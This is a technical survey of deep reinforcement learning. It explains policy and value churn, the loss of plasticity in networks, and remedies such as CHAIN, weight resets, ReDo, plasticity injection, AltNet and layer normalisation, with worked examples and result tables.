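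$$c_Q = Q_{\theta'}(\bar s, \bar a) - Q_{\theta}(\bar s, \bar a), \qquad c_\pi = \pi_{\phi'}(\bar s) - \pi_{\phi}(\bar s)$$

### How often one update changes the preferred action

DQN has no policy network. Its policy is based on the greedy action, which is the action with the highest estimated value. Value churn alone can therefore change the policy, and a small amount is enough when the two highest-valued actions have similar estimates. If the estimates for left and right are 10.0 and 9.9, an update that lowers only the estimate for left by 0.2 makes right the greedy action.

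Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes an agent's greedy action in 15 Atari games. They compared each agent's network with a copy one update older, using states from the replay buffer. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states on average in DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6% in R2D2, which has a recurrent network, a different optimiser and much larger batches. At 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates would change its greedy action a million times in each state, on average.

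This surprised people in the field. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

Much of the churn is harmless because different actions often lead to the same result. For example, going up and then left can end in the same place as going left and then up. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the agent's performance had levelled off near the optimum.

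To look for the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues continued training good agents on data from a policy that no longer changed. Churn stayed high, even when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns from actual play. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They think churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Churn evidently does not require moving targets or shifting data, though they may make it more harmful.

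### The cycle between values and policies

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, described how the two kinds of churn could feed each other. For one training example $(s, a)$ and a policy that picks a single continuous action in each state, they approximate churn as

$$c_Q \approx \alpha\, k_\theta(\bar s, \bar a, s, a)\,\delta(s,a), \qquad c_\pi \approx \alpha\, k_\phi(\bar s, s)\,\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)$$

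Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, and $k_\theta$ and $k_\phi$ are entries of the two networks' neural tangent kernels. The gradient $\nabla_a Q_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the action would raise its estimated value.

The cycle starts when an update to the value network changes its estimates outside the batch. The slopes of those estimates also change, and because the policy network follows the slopes, it learns different actions. Updating the policy network then changes its actions in other states.

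These new actions alter the next targets. Suppose the policy's action in some state shifts by 0.1, and the estimated value rises by 3 per unit of action. The state's estimated value then rises by about 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the previous state also rises by about 0.3, although no reward has changed. The value network trains on the altered target while the agent collects data with the altered policy, so both changes affect the next update.

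PPO has a related problem, because the clipping that discourages large policy changes applies only to the current batch. Suppose training on one batch raises an action's probability to 1.15 times its old value, within the usual limit of 1.2. If training on another batch happens to raise it by a further 10%, the probability reaches about 1.27 times its old value, and clipping has no effect on it until that action appears in a batch again.

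The analysis explains how churn from one update biases the next, but it is less clear whether these biases build up over a long run or mostly cancel out, since churn can push an estimate in either direction.

### A penalty on churn

Tang and Berseth tried to weaken the cycle with a method called CHAIN. Along with each training batch, the agent draws a separate reference batch and adds a penalty for changing the outputs on it. If $q_i$ is the current value estimate for the $i$-th of $n$ reference examples, and $q_i^{\text{old}}$ is the estimate before the last update, the value network's penalty is

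$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i - q_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

A similar term keeps the policy network close to its previous policy. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the change the next update will make. The weights after that update don't exist yet, so CHAIN compares the current weights with the previous ones. If the last update raised a reference state's estimate from 5.0 to 5.4, the penalty pulls it back towards 5.0, even if 5.4 was more accurate.

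CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also improved PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks. With SAC and a similar agent, the policy penalty often helped. The value penalty helped only slightly, perhaps because target networks already limit value churn.

Some of the largest gains came with bigger networks, which had more policy churn. These are the average final returns of PPO over six runs of 10 million steps:

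| Robot | Standard network | Four times wider | Four times wider, with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

Another of their experiments suggests that CHAIN also helps in ways other than breaking the cycle. They added it to IQL, which learns from a fixed dataset and trains its value networks without using the policy's actions, so changes in the policy can't affect the targets or the data. The value penalty and the policy penalty still each raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, but several of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

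### From churn to loss of plasticity

Tang and Berseth mentioned plasticity only briefly. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, developed the connection. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the list of errors on all inputs, $K$ the NTK, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $S$ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each input in the batch and 0 elsewhere. With a squared-error loss, one update changes the errors to about

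$$\mathcal{E}_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta K S)\,\mathcal{E}_t$$

The same kernel therefore determines how fast the network corrects its errors and how much churn it has. Suppose a network is updated once on each of two inputs in turn. Both diagonal entries of the kernel are 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The off-diagonal entries are 0 if the two gradients are unrelated, and 0.9 if they are strongly correlated.

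| Errors at the start | After two updates, unrelated gradients | After two updates, correlated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1.15 and −0.73 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.28 |

Correlated gradients speed up learning when the inputs need the same correction, but when the inputs need opposite corrections, each update undoes much of the other and the network barely improves.

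Tang and colleagues argue that a network tends to fit its first task with a simple function, which makes the gradients of different inputs more alike and lowers the rank of the kernel. The network starts the next task with these correlated gradients, so an update for one input changes the outputs for other inputs more. They think this growing churn and the falling rank then reinforce each other from task to task, and that training becomes less stable and less accurate.

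If gradients keep their size and become more correlated, churn must grow. It is much less obvious that churn lowers the rank further, as the second half of this argument claims. Without that step, churn could be only a by-product of the damage.

They extended CHAIN to changing tasks and called the result C-CHAIN. To explain how a churn penalty could preserve rank, they differentiated the churn itself. For a training input with output gradient $g$, a reference input with output gradient $\bar g$, and a fixed target,

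$$\nabla_\theta\left(\delta\,\bar g^{\top} g\right) = \delta\,\nabla_\theta\left(\bar g^{\top} g\right) - \left(\bar g^{\top} g\right) g$$

The first term can make the two gradients less correlated. The second term points along $g$, as the ordinary update does, so it acts like a change in the step size. In practice, however, CHAIN treats the earlier outputs as fixed targets and doesn't differentiate through the update, so any effect on the correlations is indirect. As future work, Tang and colleagues suggest a more direct version that would estimate second derivatives.

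### C-CHAIN on changing tasks

The researchers tested C-CHAIN in 24 environments, each with its own series of tasks. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, in which each new task added a different fixed offset to the agent's observations. Sixteen were Procgen games, in which the agent trained on five levels for 2 million steps each. The base agent in all of these was PPO.

They compared C-CHAIN with several remedies that act on the weights or the optimiser. L2 Init penalises distance from the initial weights, TRAC is an optimiser that pulls weights back towards their initial values, and weight clipping limits the size of the weights. ReDo reinitialises dormant units, and AdamRel adapts the Adam optimiser to changing targets. The scores are average returns over all of training, summed across environments, with six runs for each.

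| Agent | Control problems | Procgen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −1,157 | 55.0 |
| PPO, restarted from scratch for each task | −147 | 70.8 |
| TRAC | −407 | 77.3 |
| Weight clipping | −291 | 57.1 |
| L2 Init | −244 | 73.0 |
| Layer normalisation | not tested | 75.2 |
| ReDo | not tested | 61.2 |
| AdamRel | not tested | 61.4 |
| C-CHAIN | −221 | 101.8 |

The Procgen result is strong because C-CHAIN had the highest average in 14 of the 16 games, so its lead doesn't come from large scores in a few games. On the control problems, however, its lead depends entirely on MountainCar, where the agent must rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. Without that problem, L2 Init's total would be 125 and C-CHAIN's would be 25.

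C-CHAIN also improved PPO on three series of robot tasks and raised DoubleDQN's average from 22.0 to 29.5 on a series of three MinAtar games.

These tests measured how well the agent learned the current task, but they didn't measure forgetting. C-CHAIN draws its reference batch from the agent's latest experience, so it doesn't need to know when the task changes, but it also does nothing specific to protect performance on old tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) tested C-CHAIN, TRAC and ReDo together with evolutionary methods, which try out random changes to the weights. They found that the three PPO variants restored some plasticity but increased forgetting.

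Each method's score was its performance on tasks it had just learned, minus its later forgetting. In eight of 18 settings, one of the evolutionary methods did significantly better than every PPO-based agent. No PPO-based agent did significantly better than both evolutionary methods in any setting.

### What an agent can lose when churn falls

A network with no churn would generalise no better than a lookup table. The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the example with two inputs, it would discourage the correlated gradients in both rows of the table, including the row where they help.

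Removing churn may do less harm when the network generalises little anyway. Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning tends to produce value networks whose gradients are only weakly aligned. This seems to conflict with the growing correlation that Tang and colleagues describe, but Tang and colleagues measured PPO's policy network over a series of tasks, so both findings could be right.

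Churn may also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues tested this with DoubleDQN, which normally takes a random action 1% of the time after early training. When they removed those random actions, it still learned well in many games. When they kept the random actions but had the agent act with its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, performance fell in some games. With neither random actions nor a rapidly changing policy, performance collapsed in most of them.

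DQN seems to have more churn than it needs for this purpose. Most of the benefit remained when the network that chose the actions copied the latest weights only about every 1,000 updates. That doesn't prove that a churn penalty is safe, because each copy still contained all the changes since the last one. Advantage learning provides better evidence. It lowers the values of inferior actions so that the greedy action changes less often. This cut churn substantially, and the agent still learned without random actions.

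PPO samples its actions at random, so it may depend less on churn for exploration. Even so, C-CHAIN learned slowly at first in MountainCar, which requires more exploration than the other control problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that C-CHAIN's penalty slowed the spread of exploratory behaviour to new states. Ordinary PPO learned faster in MountainCar but then collapsed, so on balance the penalty helped.

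### Is churn a cause or a symptom?

In the Procgen game Starpilot, the kernel of ordinary PPO lost rank during training while its off-diagonal entries grew. C-CHAIN kept the rank high and the off-diagonal entries small. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one game, and the two measurements aren't independent because both come from the same kernel. The researchers calculated that kernel from the gradients of PPO's loss on 100 small batches, whereas the theory concerns the gradients of the network's output on individual inputs.

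C-CHAIN also reduced the diagonal entries, so the gradients themselves were smaller, and some of the benefit could have come from smaller updates. To separate the effects, Tang and colleagues split the penalty's gradient into a part parallel to PPO's own gradient and a part perpendicular to it. In Starpilot and one other game, each part helped by itself, and the perpendicular part helped more, so changing the step size doesn't fully explain the benefit. But the perpendicular part includes every effect of the penalty except speeding up or slowing down PPO's update, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation between gradients.

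It is also unclear how much of C-CHAIN's improvement came from preserving plasticity. On Procgen, C-CHAIN did much better than an agent that started each level with a fresh network. The researchers attribute this to fresh agents losing plasticity within each level. But C-CHAIN may also have carried useful skills from one level to the next, or its penalty may make PPO a better algorithm in general, as it did on single robot tasks. In a series of walking and running tasks for a four-legged robot, ordinary PPO averaged 250 and an agent restarted for each task averaged 235, so PPO showed no overall loss of plasticity. C-CHAIN still raised the average to 315. It would be fairer to compare C-CHAIN with a C-CHAIN agent restarted for each task.

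High churn can occur in a network that learns well. Schaul and colleagues found the most policy churn early in training, when networks are usually at their most plastic, although the values of different actions may also be closer together then. A network with low churn can also lose plasticity. In Rainbow's late visits to Alien, the gradients had almost vanished, so its updates should have caused little churn, yet it could barely learn. The theoretical analysis in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* likewise predicts that learning fails once too few fast directions remain, even if the outputs are stable.

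Supervised learning provides the clearest evidence against churn as a general cause of plasticity loss. When Tang and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks with randomly labelled handwritten digits, C-CHAIN raised average accuracy only from 15% to 25%, while L2 Init reached 86%. They suggest that churn matters more in reinforcement learning because of the cycle between values and policies. This is plausible, because Schaul and colleagues found far less churn in an ordinary digit classifier, whose predicted label for an average image changed only about ten times during training. But the results with random labels also mean that networks can lose most of their plasticity without this cycle, and that C-CHAIN helps little when they do.

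## Restoring plasticity by resetting weights

One remedy for a network that has stopped learning is to give it new weights, but the old weights store what the agent has learned. Researchers have tried replacing the whole network, only some of its layers or units, or a small part of each weight's value.

### Full and last-layer resets

Nikishin and colleagues proposed resets as a remedy for the primacy bias. At fixed intervals, the agent draws new random weights for some or all of its layers, clears the optimiser statistics for those layers, and continues training. It keeps its replay buffer, and training on the stored transitions quickly rebuilds the policy. On cheetah-run, SAC needed only a few thousand steps to return to its earlier score. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent they tested had to learn almost from scratch.

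They reset a different share of the network for each agent. For SAC, which received the robots' positions and speeds directly, they reset every layer every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls robots from images, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval. For SPR, an Atari agent based on Rainbow, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. Resetting SPR's whole network clearly hurt its performance. They suggest that an Atari agent stores more of its knowledge in its visual features, which are harder to relearn.

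With the best settings for each version, resets raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656 on ten robot tasks and DrQ's from 569 to 762 on 19 tasks, where a perfect score is 1,000. On 26 Atari games, resets raised SPR's score from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. SAC's confidence intervals overlapped slightly, so its gain was less clear than the other two.

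Resetting DrQ's layers to their original random values worked about as well as drawing new ones, so the old network's trouble came from training, not from an unlucky initialization. The first reset usually brought most of the benefit, but some tasks needed more, and Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten per run. Resets also rescued agents whose value estimates had diverged, giving them another chance to find a stable solution.

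### More updates per step

An agent can learn more from each environment step by making more updates on its stored data, but without resets this eventually ruins its performance. These are SAC's average scores with single-step targets, from the same study:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

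At one update per step, resets lowered the average, though the confidence intervals overlap. A likely reason is that the agent spends more of its time relearning. Suppose it needs 100,000 updates to recover. At 32 updates per step, recovery takes about 3,000 of the 200,000 steps between resets. At one update per step, it takes 100,000 steps, half of the interval.

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues explain that frequent updates make a network lose its ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore reset the network more often at higher replay ratios. The library nnabla-rl includes their version of SAC, called SR-SAC, and by default resets it every 2.56 million updates, which is every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step and every 20,000 steps at 128. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*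 (2024) used SR-SAC, with 32 updates per step and full resets, as a baseline for learning from little data.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Going from 9 to 32 updates per step more than triples the number of updates, but in the table it raises SAC's score only from 628 to 651. High replay ratios therefore make most sense when collecting data is slow or expensive, as it is with a real robot.

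### Shrink and perturb

A softer reset keeps part of every weight. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams introduced shrink and perturb in 2020 for networks that continue training when new data arrive. At chosen times, it applies

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + s\,\epsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $s$ sets its size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged, so before the noise is added the agent would still choose the same greedy actions. The outputs themselves shrink, however. Halving the weights in three layers cuts every value estimate to an eighth, and these estimates feed into the next targets.

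A closely related method moves each weight part of the way towards a new random value. The Atari agent SR-SPR, also from D'Oro and colleagues, moves its convolutional layers 20% of the way and fully resets its later layers. This allowed it to make up to 16 updates per step, whereas DQN makes one update every four steps.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) found that a larger network did better when each reset moved the convolutional layers 50% of the way toward random values, rather than 20%. If a weight is 4 and its random replacement is 0.1, a 20% move gives 3.22 and a 50% move gives 2.05. Their agent, BBF, resets every 40,000 updates, which at its usual eight updates per step is every 5,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes of play.

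BBF averaged above human level across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. Training took about six hours on a single GPU. It scored roughly twice as high as SR-SPR for a similar amount of computation. Resets were only one of several changes, which also included a much larger network and weight decay.

In one of those changes, BBF gradually shortens its targets from ten steps of actual rewards to three over the first 10,000 updates after each reset. Longer targets rely less on the network's own estimates, which are least reliable just after a reset.

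### Replacing the least useful units

A full reset discards units that work well along with those that don't. Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces only a few units at a time. For each unit it keeps a running utility

$$u \leftarrow \eta u + (1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's output, $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ controls how slowly the average changes. A unit has low utility if it is rarely active or if the next layer barely uses it. The algorithm regularly replaces a small fraction of the units with the lowest utility, giving them random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of 0.0001, it replaces one unit every ten updates.

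A new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility is also zero, so the algorithm would soon replace it. A maturity threshold prevents this by protecting each new unit for a set number of updates.

ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a fixed replacement rate. At regular intervals, it resets every unit whose dormancy score is at or below the threshold, usually 0.1, by randomizing its incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a completely dead unit doesn't change the network's output, and resetting a unit with an average activation of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 2 removes an average input of only 0.1 from the next layer.

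The revived unit learns in two stages. At first, its incoming weights have no gradient, because the error reaches them through the outgoing weights, which start at zero. The outgoing weights do have a gradient if the unit is active for some inputs. Once updates have moved them away from zero, the incoming weights can learn as well.

Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games at 0.25 to 2 updates per step. Ordinary DQN collapsed at the higher update rates, while DQN with ReDo improved. At one update per step, ReDo also did better than resetting the second-to-last layer. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width helped DQN much less than ReDo did, and left about the same percentage of units dormant.

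A control experiment replaced the same number of units as ReDo, but picked either random units or the most active ones. Performance collapsed in both cases, so new weights alone don't explain ReDo's success. The agent also needs to keep the units it is using. ReDo still leaves some dormant units, and its threshold needs tuning.

Elsayed and Mahmood's utility-based perturbed gradient descent works on individual weights and never fully resets them. It estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight $w$ became zero, using the gradient $g$ and the curvature $c$ for that weight:

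$$U \approx -g\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,w^2$$

It then scales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, writes the result as $\bar U$, and changes each weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(1-\bar U)(g+\xi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is random noise. A weight with a scaled utility of 0.7 receives only 30% of the usual update and noise, while one with 0.1 receives 90%. The method is meant to reduce forgetting and loss of plasticity together, by protecting useful weights and keeping the others changeable. Elsayed and Mahmood report that it avoided a fall in performance that PPO agents trained with Adam suffered after their early progress.

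The method has to store a utility for every weight. It also measures utility on current data, so a weight that matters only for an earlier task can lose its protection once that task's data are gone.

### Plasticity injection

Most resets change the agent's behaviour as well as its plasticity, so it can be hard to tell which change helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* describes a way to add new trainable weights without changing any output. It divides the network into an encoder $\phi$, made up of the early layers, and a head $h$, made up of the rest. At the moment of injection, it freezes the old head and adds two identical heads with new random weights:

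$$Q = h_{\text{old}}(\phi) + h_{\text{new}}(\phi) - h_{\text{copy}}(\phi)$$

Only $h_{\text{new}}$ and the encoder continue to train, so the new head learns a correction to the old one. Suppose the old head gives an action a value of 7.0, and the new head and its copy each give 0.3. The total is 7.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 7.0, as before. If training later raises the new head's output to 1.1 while the encoder stays the same, the total becomes 7.8.

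To test for lost plasticity, researchers can take a saved agent that has stopped improving and continue training it with and without injection. Both versions start with the same values, behaviour and number of trainable weights. If the injected agent improves and the other doesn't, the old head had probably lost plasticity.

The paper tried this with DoubleDQN on 57 Atari games, injecting after 25, 50 or 100 million of the 200 million frames:

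| Game | Effect of injection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Final score doubled | Severe loss of plasticity, from around 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Faster learning towards the end | Loss of plasticity after about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Stayed on the same plateau | Poor exploration |
| Robotank | Little difference | No sign of lost plasticity |

In Assault, the agent stalled at a score of about 2,800. At that point enemies begin to appear from the sides, so the agent has to shoot left and right, two actions it had learned to ignore. The failed injection led the researchers to look for this explanation.

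Across all the games, injection consistently improved performance in 12, improved it slightly in 18, made a negligible difference in 24 and worsened it in 3. These counts are approximate because the researchers sorted the games by looking at learning curves from only three runs each. Resetting only the optimiser's statistics for the last two layers, without adding new weights, had little effect.

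The test is better at detecting lost plasticity than at ruling it out. It replaces only the last two of the network's five layers, so it could miss damage in the encoder. Gains after the replacement aren't conclusive either, because the frozen heads enlarge the network and learning a correction may be easier than changing the old head. The paper calls lost plasticity its best interpretation of the gains.

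Researchers can also apply plasticity injection to only part of an agent. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it separately to the policy and value networks of agents that control robots from images. It concluded that loss of plasticity in the value network is the main reason these agents need so much data. Nikishin and colleagues also found that resetting DrQ's value network helped more than resetting its policy network.

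A single injection after 50 million frames raised the overall Atari score by about 20% compared with resets, shrink and perturb, or a wider head. None of those alternatives differed significantly from doing nothing. Further injections helped only in smaller networks. Triggering the injection when the weights reached three times their original size worked as well as injecting at a fixed time. The weights could reach that size after only 20 million frames in Enduro, but could take more than 200 million in Robotank.

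Injection takes more memory and training time than leaving the network alone. But starting with a small network and injecting later did about as well as using a larger network from the beginning, and saved about 20 hours on one GPU. Injection doesn't suit agents whose value estimates have diverged, because it preserves the bad estimates, which a full reset would remove.

### Avoiding the drop in performance

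The main objection to resets is that they erase knowledge the agent is still using. Even if the agent recovers within a few thousand steps, a real robot could fall or damage something in that time. Nikishin and colleagues suggested training the new network on stored data before letting it act, or gradually shifting from the old policy to the new one.

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) keeps a group of networks and resets them at different times. Each network proposes an action, the oldest member's value network rates the proposals, and higher-rated actions are more likely to be chosen. In the paper's experiments, this method prevented the performance collapses that followed ordinary resets and improved results even at low replay ratios.

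In later tests by *AltNet*, however, the ensemble's performance still fell sharply after resets, because a newly reset network can still act. AltNet itself keeps two networks but lets only one of them act. The other trains on the shared replay buffer. At each switch, the trained network takes over and AltNet resets the one that had been acting. With $N$ networks, $R$ updates per step and a reset interval of $U$ updates, the number of steps between switches is

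$$\frac{U}{R\,N}$$

With $U$ = 200,000 and two networks, AltNet switches networks every 100,000 steps at one update per step, and every 25,000 steps at four updates per step. A newly reset network therefore trains for one full switching interval before it acts.

The researchers compared the methods on four robot tasks, with ten runs for each. The scores are average returns over all of training, so an agent scores lower if it learns slowly or performs badly after a reset.

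| Agent | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with full resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

A second table in the paper gives different averages for some of the tasks, but AltNet leads overall in both tables. Its advantage over the ensemble is modest. On quadruped-run with four updates per step, the ensemble did slightly better.

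AltNet trains two networks, but its benefit doesn't come from their combined size. Two smaller networks with as many weights in total as one SAC network did about as well as the full-size pair, and four networks did no better than two. When the researchers stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, performance declined, even though learning had slowed by then.

Hare and Tortoise, which Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids random weights altogether. One copy of the network, the hare, trains normally. The other, the tortoise, follows it as a slow moving average:

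$$\theta_{\text{tortoise}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{tortoise}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{hare}}$$

At intervals, the method replaces the hare's weights with the tortoise's. If $m$ is 0.999, the hare's last 1,000 updates account for about 63% of the tortoise's running average. The reset therefore undoes part of the hare's recent changes but keeps what has built up over a longer period. The method improved strong agents on the same 26-game Atari benchmark that BBF used. But because the tortoise averages the hare's weights, it will also deteriorate if the hare deteriorates steadily. The method is therefore better suited to slowing a loss of plasticity than to repairing a network that has already lost it.

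### Calibrated partial resets

*Calibrated Partial Resets* attributes part of the instability to the all-or-nothing way in which methods such as ReDo replace units. Its method, CPR, makes small changes to every unit and larger ones to units that learn little. It measures a unit's utility $u$ by the average size of the gradients for its incoming weights, divided by the average for the layer. Every 1,000 updates, it moves the incoming weights towards new random ones and the outgoing weights towards zero by the fraction

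$$r = \rho\,\min\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{\kappa(u-1)}},\ 1\right)$$

In the ant experiment, $\rho$ was 0.015 and $\kappa$ was 16. A unit with average or lower utility therefore moves 1.5% of the way. A unit 10% above average moves about 0.5%, and one 50% above average barely moves. If a unit stayed below average for 100,000 updates and training didn't change it, about 22% of its old weights would remain.

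The researchers compared the typical returns of PPO agents over 15 runs on the ant in their 400-million-step version of the changing-friction test. ReGraMa works like ReDo but selects units by their gradient scores.

| Method | Peak return | Final return | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 | None |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 | 5% |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 | 7% |
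| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 | 4% |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 15% |
| CPR | 8,380 | 7,494 | 6% |

The researchers measured the training times on a humanoid robot, where CPR also had the highest final return. CPR was the only method that never collapsed. They defined a collapse as a lasting fall in return of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak. The threshold matters because an agent with a low peak has less far to fall. With a threshold of 4,000, CPR still had no collapses, while Adam, ReDo, ReGraMa and continual backpropagation each collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

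The comparison may exaggerate the problems with full unit resets. After tuning, the researchers used a ReDo threshold of 0.65, far above the usual 0.1, with a check every 100 updates. At that setting, ReDo resets many units that are still quite active, which Sokar and colleagues' control experiment suggests is harmful. However, this setting gave the best final returns of those they tried, so one that reset fewer units may not have preserved enough plasticity.

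CPR also did best on a series of robot-arm tasks and a series of three simplified Atari games. Its final score in the Atari series was 52.3, compared with 15.0 for the next best method and 1.9 for Adam, though with only five runs each. All of these tests measured how well the agent learned the current task, so none of them shows whether partial resets preserve skills from earlier tasks.

### Resets without a complete buffer

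A reset is much riskier when the agent can't train again on its earlier experience. In the 200-million-frame Atari experiments, the buffer held only the latest 4 million frames, or 2% of the total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* suggests that this is why resets brought no significant gain there, although they had worked well in short runs that kept all the data. The mildest reset and shrink-and-perturb settings in its search performed best. AltNet's performance also fell noticeably when its buffer shrank from a million transitions to 400,000.

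PPO has no long-term buffer, so after a full reset it can learn only from new data collected by a nearly random policy. In a test on the ant with constant friction, ordinary resets made PPO collapse. AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's return and kept it until the end of the 10 million steps, because its second network trains on the trajectories that the acting network collects. However, if the resets also returned the policy's $\sigma$ to its starting value, renewed exploration could account for some of the gain, as it did in Grieco and colleagues' experiments.

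The old network can also replace the buffer. Igl and colleagues use distillation, training a new network to copy the old one's outputs before the new one takes over. This transfers the old network's abilities but can also transfer its mistakes, whereas a buffer lets the new network learn directly from the original rewards.

When an agent learns a series of tasks, even a large buffer may hold data from only the most recent ones, as SAC's did in the parking experiment. A full reset at the end of that experiment would have erased any remaining skill at the first two kinds of parking space, and the agent would have had no stored data from which to relearn it.

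## Keeping a network trainable through normalisation, penalties and design

Resets replace a network's weights once they have become hard to train. Other remedies act at every update or change the network's design, so the agent doesn't suddenly lose what it knows. Many come from supervised learning, and most target one of the internal changes that accompany loss of plasticity, such as growing weights or dead units.

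### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's pre-activations separately for each input. If the layer has pre-activations $a_1, \dots, a_H$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, each one becomes

$$\hat{a}_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i - m}{s} + \beta_i$$

where the network learns $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. While these stay near their usual starting values of 1 and 0, the pre-activations can't all become negative at once, so the layer can't die as a whole.

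Normalisation also lets gradients reach dead units. Suppose three ReLU units have pre-activations of −3, 1 and 2. Without normalisation, raising the first to −2 would change nothing, because its output would still be zero. With normalisation, the same change moves the outputs of the other two from 0.46 and 0.93 to 0.39 and 0.98, because the first unit affects the mean and standard deviation. The loss therefore depends on the dead unit's pre-activation, so its incoming weights receive a gradient and the unit may recover.

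Klein and colleagues report that layer normalisation also curbs large gradients and overestimated values, but that nobody knows which effect matters most. Layer normalisation combined with weight decay stabilises Baird's example, in which temporal-difference learning otherwise makes the weights grow without bound. Some recent agents use normalisation instead of target networks and perform as well or better.

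It greatly improved SAC agents on tasks with a simulated dog, where their gradients otherwise exploded, but it made agents worse on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

A related method divides the last hidden layer's feature vector by its length, so that large weights in earlier layers can't inflate the value estimates. When Hussing and colleagues applied it to agents that had made a huge number of updates on their first few samples, these agents could match agents that had trained normally. This supports the view that diverging value estimates caused much of the damage from those early updates.

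### Fixing the length of the weights

In a normalised network, growing weights lower the effective learning rate. To prevent this, Normalize-and-Project, from Lyle and colleagues, adds a regular rescaling of each weight matrix:

$$W \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{W}{\|W\|}$$

Here $\rho$ is the matrix's length at the start of training. If a layer's weights have grown to (6, 8) from an initial length of 5, the projection returns them to (3, 4). The direction doesn't change, so a normalised layer gives the same output, but later updates have as large an effect as they did at the start of training.

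The learned scales and offsets, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, can also drift. The method can either rescale them too or penalise their distance from their starting values, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticine*, an open-source collection of remedies.

The projection also stops the steps from shrinking when smaller steps would be useful, so the researcher may have to lower the learning rate explicitly. According to Klein and colleagues, a simple linear decrease was enough. But an agent that keeps meeting new tasks can't lower its learning rate forever, so it would also need a rule for raising it again.

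### Pulling weights towards zero or towards their starting values

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small by adding a penalty of $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. However, Klein and colleagues note that it often interferes with training, especially in value-based agents. It may also lower the rank of the weight matrices and leave some units with weights too close to zero to learn quickly.

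L2 Init pulls the weights towards their initial values $\theta_0$ instead:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

L2 Init works like a gradual reset of the weights that the network isn't using. If the training loss doesn't depend on a weight, only the penalty changes that weight. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, each update multiplies the weight's distance from its starting value by $1 - 2\alpha\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, about 14% of the distance remains after 1,000 updates. A weight that strongly affects the loss stays closer to its trained value.

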